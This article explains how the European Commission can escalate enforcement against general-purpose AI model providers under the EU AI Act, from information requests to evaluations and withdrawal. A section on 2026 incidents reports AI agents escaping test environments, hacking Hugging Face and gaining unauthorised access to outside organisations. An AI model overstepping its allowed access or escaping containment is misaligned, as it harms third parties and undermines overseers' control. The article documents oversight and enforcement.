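# How the EU can escalate from an information request to the withdrawal of an AI model, compared with the NRC action matrix

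## Who can act against a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and on what legal basis?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people and businesses use. A shorter part covers the general-purpose AI models on which many of those products run, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI. Only the European Commission can enforce the rules for these models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the companies behind the models, test the models itself, require the companies to reduce risks and, as the strongest measure, require them to take a model off the EU market. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has to decide when and how strongly to intervene with a company. For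 power reactors it uses the action matrix, a published table that sets the expected level of oversight for each plant according to its safety performance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the Commission new powers over some AI systems. Its only change to the articles on classifying models, on model providers' duties and on enforcement against providers was to the rules on codes of practice. The Commission publishes each article of the Act online under its own title, such as *Article 51*.

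### Models, providers and systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which holds the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications, however its developer releases it. Models used for research, development or prototyping are excluded until they reach the market. Because "significant generality" is vague, the Act's preamble adds a rule of thumb, which the Commission repeated in its March 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. A model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts. A model that handles only text or only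 images can also qualify if it is flexible enough within that medium.

The provider is the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers in third countries as well as those in the Union (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that offers its model only as part of its own chatbot has, as a rule, still placed the model on the market. The preamble makes an exception for models used purely internally, but not for those with systemic risk. According to a European Commission FAQ, companies that fine-tune someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases.

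The Act defines systemic risk narrowly, as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the chain of products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the standard rises as those models improve. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the dangers the Commission has in mind are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

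A model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways under the European Commission's *Article 51*. It may have high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, acting on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the first route comes with a shortcut. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when

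cumulative training compute > 10^25 floating-point operations.

A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Training a model with 10^25 of these operations costs tens of millions of euros, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the European Commission cited in its questions and answers. The 10^25 figure was still in the text in force on 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it by delegated act (secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block) as hardware and algorithms improve.

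Compute is only a proxy for systemic risk, and the Act allows for error in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses none, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include evaluations of its capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools.

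Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will. The two weeks can start before training ends, because a developer that has reserved the computing power for a large training run knows roughly how much it will use in total. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified it about, it may designate the model as posing systemic risk, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

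### What providers must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory arm for these models) or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) and information on its architecture and use, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

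Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024). The representative is a person or company with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations, and gives the Commission someone in the EU to deal with.

Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of systemic-risk models. As worded in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, it requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. It must track, document and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.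 The Act generally does not cover research before release, but the European Commission reads Article 55 as applying during the development of a model intended for the market. In 2025, the Commission said it expected talks with providers to start early in that phase.

These duties are broad, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to make them more specific. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

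Signing a code of practice gives a provider limited help. Once the Commission has assessed a code as adequate, a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only European harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties they cover. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the Union by formally approving it, partly on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". Under Article 55(2) in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Signatories can also expect more trust and fewer information requests, according to Christoph's account of the Commission's guidelines. The European Commission's *Article 101* directs the Commission to take commitments under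 the Code into account when setting the amount of a fine.

### Who holds the powers

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes enforcement of the Act as a whole as a hybrid system shared between the member states and the Commission, but they share very little of the enforcement for general-purpose models. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce this part of the Act, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*).

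The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3 describes it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, and the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures, so the same institution holds both powers.

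It is less clear whether the AI Office has the staff for the job. Christoph judges it significantly under-resourced and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Omnibus has since entitled the AI Office to adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

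Three other bodies have a part, and none of them can order a provider to do anything under these powers:

- The European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board) consists of representatives of the member states. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model and must inform it of any measure under Articles 91 to 94. Neither article requires its consent.
- The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a model, under the European Commission's *Article 90*. It can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, under the European Commission's *Article 91*, and its members can carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf.
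- National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Where a model stands in the way of that work, they may ask the Commission to use its powers, if this is necessary and proportionate.

Since the Omnibus, the AI Office has also had exclusive competence under Article 75 over certain AI systems, mainly those built on a model from the same company or corporate group and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Articles 75 to 75d set out a separate procedure for these systems, which includes on-site inspections and formal decisions of non-compliance.

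### When the rules apply

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could talk to providers but not compel them. It has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The Omnibus did not change either August start date, though it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

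Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, whether an updated release must already comply may depend on whether it is a new model or a later stage of the old one. In March 2025 the Commission took the position that different stages of a model's development are not different models, which leaves room for argument about a model that is updated every few months.

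### The steps in the Act

Most of the steps below are requests from the Commission. Failure to comply with a request can lead to a fine under Article 101.

| Step | Article | Who acts | Stated trigger | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | 90 | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that the model meets the conditions of Article 51 | The Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, after informing the Board |
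| Structured dialogue (optional talks) | 91(2), 92(7), 93(2) | AI Office | None; possible before a request for information, access or measures | No stated duty to take part |
| Information request | 91 | Commission | Assessment of the provider's compliance, or a substantiated request from the scientific panel | The provider must supply the information within the period set |
| Evaluation | 92 | AI Office after consulting the Board, or experts whom the Commission appoints | Information under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or a systemic-risk model needs investigation for systemic risks at Union level | The provider must give access to the model on request |
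| Compliance measures | 93(1)(a) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | The provider must take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 |
| Mitigation measures | 93(1)(b) | Commission | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level | The provider must implement the mitigation |
| Binding commitments | 93(3) | Commission | The provider of a systemic-risk model offers mitigation during structured dialogue | The commitments bind the provider, and the Commission may declare that it has no further grounds for action |
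| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93(1)(c) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate", with no further condition | The provider must limit supply of the model, stop it, or take back what it has supplied |
| Fine | 101 | Commission | Intentional or negligent infringement, or failure to comply with a request for information, access or measures | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

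The Act does not describe the Commission's powers as a ladder, and it has no general rule that the Commission must use them in order. Some steps do depend on an earlier one under the Act's wording. The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only after an information request has fallen short, request mitigation measures only after an evaluation, and make commitments binding only if the provider offered them in a structured dialogue. Christoph describes the powers to request information, to evaluate and to request measures as "designed to escalate in sequence", which goes further than the law but is a fair account of how a cautious regulator would probably use them.

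## What leads the Commission to question a provider, and what must the provider answer?

The Commission may question a provider of a general-purpose AI model without suspecting it of an infringement. Article 91 of the AI Act requires at most that the Commission need the answers to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. But the AI Office has a small staff and dozens of providers to watch, so whom it questions, and about what, depends a good deal on how it learns of possible problems.

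### How the AI Office learns of possible problems

Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act and keep to codes of practice. The Office can do some of this without the provider's help, such as checking whether the provider has published the summary of its training content that Article 53 requires. The Commission questioned some companies in August 2026 because they had not published one. Compliance with other duties, such as protecting a systemic-risk model against theft, cannot be seen from outside. Before the enforcement powers applied, Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety among the AI Office's staff of 140. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story of 31 July, reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

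Downstream providers, the companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, have a right to complain under Article 89(2). They are well placed to notice some infringements, because Article 53 entitles them to information about the model and they know when they haven't received it. Under the procedure described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, the complainant explains why it counts as a downstream provider, makes a reasoned case that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, attaches evidence where it can and emails a signed form to the AI Office. The complaint cannot be anonymous, which may deter a company whose product depends on that provider. According to the legal briefing on Mondaq, a complaint does not settle liability or lead to a penalty by itself, but it can supply the facts for an information request.

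Members of the public have no equivalent form. The AI Office runs a general complaints tool, but it covers AI systems and excludes the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55. For example, a novelist who believes a company has no proper copyright policy for its model cannot use the tool to report this.

The AI Office's whistleblower tool covers model providers. Engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously in any EU language through a secure inbox. There they can also follow the report's progress and answer the AI Office's questions without giving their names. Before a model is released, the AI Office sees mostly what the provider chooses to show it, so an insider may be its best independent source.

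A provider can meet its Article 55 duty to report serious incidents only if it knows what its model has done. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that companies had filed such reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said this was partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. (An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.) She added that the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

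### Qualified alerts

A qualified alert from the scientific panel is the most formal of these signals, and it comes with a deadline for the AI Office's response. Under Article 90, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete risk at Union level or a model that belongs in the systemic-risk class. That is a modest standard, and the panel need not wait for the AI Office to ask. In the text that the European Commission publishes, the alert must give reasons and contain at least:

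- the point of contact of the model's provider;
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including information it has gathered on its own initiative.

The voting rules are stricter than the evidential standard. They come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel. The panel has at most 60 experts. The Commission appoints them for renewable two-year terms, and they may not be employees of a provider. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The regulation's preamble justifies this requirement by the possible implications of an alert for the provider.

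Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or to close the alert. It may first ask the panel for more information, and the alert is not complete until the panel supplies it, so the decision can come more than two weeks after the panel first submits the alert. If the AI Office decides to act, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two other members to advise on the measures.

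An alert therefore obliges the AI Office to make a decision, but the Office chooses what to do, including whether to evaluate the model. The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, though the Office must give the panel reasons for refusing a request to obtain information from a provider.

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before it could compel providers to do anything. No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The panel may still have sent one, since alerts are not on the list of what its secretariat must publish. That list covers the members' names and declarations of interest, the rules of procedure, the conclusions of hearings, and most opinions and recommendations.

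### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. A Commission official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters report in The Indian Express, 31 July).

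The Commission did follow up, but the incidents do not explain everything it did next. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies. Many news reports presented these as a response to the hacks, and some of the questions clearly relate to them, but others concerned copyright. The Commission had also only just gained the power to send such requests, and would probably have used it that summer anyway. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the Commission's page about the panel. The clearest response to the incidents came on 6 November, when the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about them.

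Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gives the panel a larger part, stating that the AI Office sent its requests on the panel's advice. The October meeting, at least, cannot have prompted the August requests, because Virkkunen told the panel in her opening remarks that day that the first requests had already gone out (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The meeting may have influenced the November questions, but the Commission has not said so.

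Lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the problem in October. The agents were taking part in tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's reach. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

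The lawyers have a good point about what happens inside a test environment, but their argument is weaker if the model was already on sale at the time of the test, because the exemption covers only activity before release. The official's position is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier view that Article 55 applies during the development of a model intended for the market, since development includes a lot of testing.

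The Commission may not need to win this argument to request information. How a company contains its agents during tests is at least some evidence of how well it manages the risks of the models it sells. To withhold an answer, a provider would have to argue that the information could not help the Commission assess any duty that does apply. No court has yet ruled on the question.

### Structured dialogue

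The Act lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting information, access to a model or measures, but never requires it to. A provider therefore cannot object to a formal request on the ground that no talks came first. Holding talks before one kind of request does not commit the AI Office to holding them before the next.

The Act does not specify how long a structured dialogue lasts, who attends or what record the parties keep, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given meeting is part of one. The distinction matters mainly if the Commission later wants to make a provider's commitments binding.

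The Commission talked to companies before it could compel them, and it depended on their goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the situation in spring 2026. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model, but they had not yet discussed access.

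These contacts affected who received a formal request in August. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also quotes her as saying that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published their training summary or had not answered informal enquiries. But according to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office judged them insufficient and still sent requests.

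### What Article 91 allows the Commission to ask

Under Article 91(1), the Commission may ask for the documentation that the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess the provider's compliance. As the sentence is worded, the necessity test applies only to the additional information. The provider must keep the documentation in any case, and the Commission does not have to explain why it needs to see it.

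The additional information can go well beyond existing documents. The Commission can ask a provider to explain how it decides that a model is safe to release, or to supply figures the provider has never compiled. It may ask for information to assess compliance with "this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act. The Mondaq briefing describes a narrower power to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Most questions will concern those articles, but the European Commission's text does not limit the power to them.

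The necessity test is much easier to meet than a requirement of suspicion would be. A regulator that does not know whether a company complies needs information to find out, so the Commission could send the same questions to many companies at once. The test still excludes questions that have no bearing on any duty under the Act, such as a general enquiry into a company's pricing. No court has yet decided how closely a question must relate to a duty.

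Under Article 91(4), each request must state its legal basis and its purpose, specify the information required, set a period for the reply and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider needs to know the purpose to judge whether a question is necessary. Article 91 sets no minimum period for the reply, so the Commission decides how long the provider gets.

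The scientific panel can also set a request in motion, but it cannot question a provider directly. Article 91(3) allows the Commission to send a request on the panel's behalf if the panel substantiates its need and if access to the information is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks. (The article refers to the tasks in Article 68(2), which in fact contains the criteria for choosing the experts. The 2025 regulation cites Article 68(3), where the tasks are, so this looks like a drafting slip.)

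The rapporteur, the panel member who leads the task, makes the application with the backing of at least a third of the members, or 20 on a full panel. This makes it easier for the panel to ask for information than to issue an alert. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the work and that the application asks for no more than the work requires in amount, scope, detail and type of information. Once the application is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to assess it and must take the provider's trade secrets into account.

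If the application succeeds, only the rapporteur and the task's two contributors may see the answers, for a limited time and through secure means. The rapporteur must first declare that the information will be used only for the stated purpose and describe how the panel will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security. These safeguards keep a provider's secrets from circulating among 60 outside experts, but they also leave the panel dependent on the AI Office for any evidence a provider does not publish.

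Article 91(5) requires the provider or its representative to answer. For a company, the people with legal authority to represent it must supply the information. Lawyers may answer on a client's behalf, but the client remains "fully responsible" if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for such errors if it made them intentionally or negligently. A provider that leaves the reply to an outside firm therefore has good reason to check it. The facts may be spread among research, security and legal teams, and a statement that one team believes can be wrong because of something another team knows.

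### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that acts as a representative for model providers. The Mondaq briefing gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right, because Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had confirmation of the requests from a Commission spokesman that same afternoon. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, mentions the post.

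The requests came in two sets. The questions on safety and security went to developers of the most advanced models and dealt with three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how the companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure around them, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model. It also asked whether the models run in environments that they cannot break out of.
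- **External evaluation.** The questions concerned how much access outside evaluators get to a model and what the company does with their safety recommendations.
- **Monitoring.** Companies had to explain how they watch the use of a model once it is available to the public.

Virkkunen has said that the AI Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. That goes a little further than Article 55, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify that outsiders must do it. The expectation that evaluators be independent comes from the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Virkkunen told reporters in October that the Commission had also enclosed guidance with its request on how companies should arrange an external evaluation, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The request thus served partly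 to tell companies what the AI Office expects of them.

In the other set, the Commission asked companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and to provide a detailed summary of their models' training data. Euractiv had reported that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none.

Virkkunen said on 9 October that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of more than 30 companies across two areas. Euractiv and the Mondaq briefing both state that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions and a separate group received the safety questions, but "more than 30" is almost certainly the total for both sets.

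Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received "additional questions" on Article 55, which suggests that at least some companies received both sets. If so, adding her figures for the two groups would count those companies twice.

The Commission at first declined to name any recipient. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen then confirmed, in an interview with European news agencies on 9 October, that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. She does not appear to have named the Chinese companies. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral in August whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

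### Did the companies have to answer?

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, Regnier used almost the same phrase in public when he explained why the Commission was not naming the companies. The phrase can have a technical meaning in EU enforcement law. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, which covers the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the office can send either a simple request or a request by formal decision. The Mondaq briefing explains that a company need not answer a simple request of that kind, but risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading. A company familiar with those rules could have mistaken the August letters for a voluntary survey.

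Article 91 does not support that reading. It provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". The request must also warn of fines for incomplete answers as well as incorrect and misleading ones, whereas under Article 75 a company can be liable for an incomplete answer only if the request took the form of a decision. Virkkunen had announced before August that information requests would become mandatory once the powers applied, and the Rhein-Zeitung report describes the August requests as binding. The title probably reflects the Commission's wish to present the letters as routine. Regnier added that talks with all the companies were continuing.

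Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for failing to comply with a request, and Article 91 does not require a second request first, so a provider that ignored the August letter because of its title would risk a fine. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company ignores the first, and the company risks a fine for silence only after that. The Commission may well intend to do this, since it resembles the move from a simple request to a formal decision under Article 75.

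### Replies and further questions

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time providers put their affairs in order and got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). He referred to further cases in which OpenAI models had used websites or communication channels in violation of the company's internal rules, including one involving RubyGems, a platform for software developers.

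Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. Their content is not public, and it is not known whether every recipient replied in full or on time.

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models had caused them. In her October remarks to the panel, Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, and in Lisbon she acknowledged that other companies had had incidents too. She did not explain why only OpenAI and Anthropic received the new questions.

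There is no public sign that the Commission has opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, although several news outlets have described it as "investigating" them, which is true in the everyday sense. Virkkunen treated an investigation as a possible next step, telling the journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always information requests and that the Commission can also open investigations. As of early December 2026, the questions of 6 November were the latest publicly known step. Nobody had reported an evaluation under Article 92, a request for measures under Article 93 or a fine.

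## When can the Commission test the model itself?

Providers write their own answers to an information request, and the AI Office cannot always check them on paper. If a company says its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, the best way to check is to test the model. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to do this, which the Act calls an evaluation, and allows the Commission to demand the access it needs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power became usable.

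### Two grounds for an evaluation

The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess whether the provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The conditions for these two kinds of evaluation differ considerably.

The Commission can evaluate any general-purpose AI model to assess compliance, but only where the information "gathered pursuant to Article 91" is insufficient. It must therefore have already sent at least one formal information request. Documents that a provider handed over in informal talks do not count as information gathered under Article 91.

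The Act does not define "insufficient". A reply can be complete and honest and still leave the AI Office unable to judge, as in the biological weapon example. A provider that ignored the request would struggle to argue that the AI Office already knew enough. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an evaluation as a possible next step after the requests of August 2026. The AI Office could take that step as soon as it found a company's answers insufficient.

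The AI Office can run an evaluation to investigate systemic risks only on systemic-risk models, but it needs neither an earlier information request nor a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's current text says the AI Office may investigate such risks "in particular following a qualified alert", which makes the alert the leading example but not the only permitted occasion. The AI Office could also act on a whistleblower's report, a serious incident or a newspaper story. Christoph mentions only the alert, which makes the power sound narrower than it is.

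Article 92 sets no standard of suspicion either. The panel needs "reason to suspect" a concrete risk before it can send an alert about one, but the AI Office can begin an evaluation without any such suspicion. On the wording alone, it could test a newly released systemic-risk model just to learn how dangerous it is. The main limits are that the Commission must give reasons when it requests access, and the access it requests must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

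The AI Office's powers over models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 are less clear. Their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so until then an evaluation for compliance would have little to assess. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers to confirm which of their models are currently subject to AI Office enforcement, which implies that some older ones are not. But an investigation of systemic risks does not require a breach of duty, so the Commission could argue that it may evaluate an older model now. A provider would probably answer that a grace period is of little use if the Commission can demand its source code in the meantime.

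The AI Office intends to use this power more sparingly than the law allows. According to the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "technical compliance dialogues" with providers are the first tool of choice, and the AI Office may use its formal powers where these talks are not sufficient. The Act does not make the formal powers conditional on such talks. Article 92 provides only that the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue about the provider's internal testing and safeguards before requesting access.

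The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation on either ground. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation sets a period for the Board's reply or obliges the AI Office to follow its advice. A provider may never learn what the Board advised, because the right to see the Commission's file does not cover the Board's internal documents and correspondence. Because the member states sit on the Board, the consultation gives all 27 governments a chance to hear of an evaluation before it begins.

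### What access the provider must give

The Commission asks for access by a formal decision, which must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the period for giving access and the possible fines. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions. The access may include:

- an API (application programming interface), the channel through which software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs;
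- internal access;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while the evaluators interact with the model.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the wording ("may include but is not limited to") allows it to ask for more. The kind of access greatly affects what an evaluation can find. Evaluators using an ordinary API see roughly what a customer sees. If they have the weights, they can also retrain the model slightly to check whether it has abilities that its safety training hides.

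The decision may set minimum technical requirements, including for latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much it processes in a given time). An evaluation may need many thousands of test runs, so a slow connection could make it useless even if the provider refused nothing. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. A filter that blocked dangerous questions before they reached the model would arguably be such a constraint if the evaluators wanted to test what the model itself can do.

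The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the evaluators' access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that kept the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or work out what the AI Office suspects. But logs also help a company notice when someone is copying its model, and thieves have reason to target evaluators who hold an advanced model's weights. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model in May 2026, journalists asked how the Commission would keep such access secure, and its spokesman gave no specifics.

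Providers must give access without undue delay and within the time limit in the decision. They can ask for more time if they give reasons before the limit expires, and the Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. If the Commission wants information in real time or close to it, it decides how and for how long the provider must share it. It may first invite the provider to suggest another method.

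These powers concern technical access. WTOP News reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation contains such a power. WTOP may have been referring to the separate procedure for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly.

The draft that the Commission published for comment in March 2026 already included this broad access. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary, noted that the draft covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The final regulation is less detailed about the evaluation itself. It does not prescribe which tests the evaluators should use or how long they may take, and it does not require the AI Office to show the provider its results as soon as they are ready. If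 the results raise a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may request mitigation measures.

### Who carries out the tests

The AI Office can test a model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. They must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, including independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Article 4 of the implementing regulation gives the Commission several ways to find them:

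- It can publish a call for expressions of interest and choose from the applicants. It can also use such a call to build a standing list, from which it can later pick experts without another selection procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
- It can hire experts through public procurement under the EU's financial rules.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, management, personnel or resources with a provider, and whether the Commission has appointed the expert to conduct evaluations before. It must also consider contracts the expert has had with any provider, including the one under evaluation, in at least the previous 12 months, but a recent contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Each expert must make a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

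An outright ban on recent contracts might have left the Commission with very few experts to choose from. Many of the organisations that can test advanced models learnt how by working with the companies that build them. Christoph calls the pool of qualified independent evaluators "thinner still" than the AI Office's own staff. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* gives some idea of its size. For a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office selected 20 organisations, partly for their experience with high-quality evaluations, and experts from 19 of them took part. Participants discussed how to score the evaluators whom providers hire to meet their duties under Article 55. These evaluators' tests can inform the AI Office, but they are not evaluations under Article 92.

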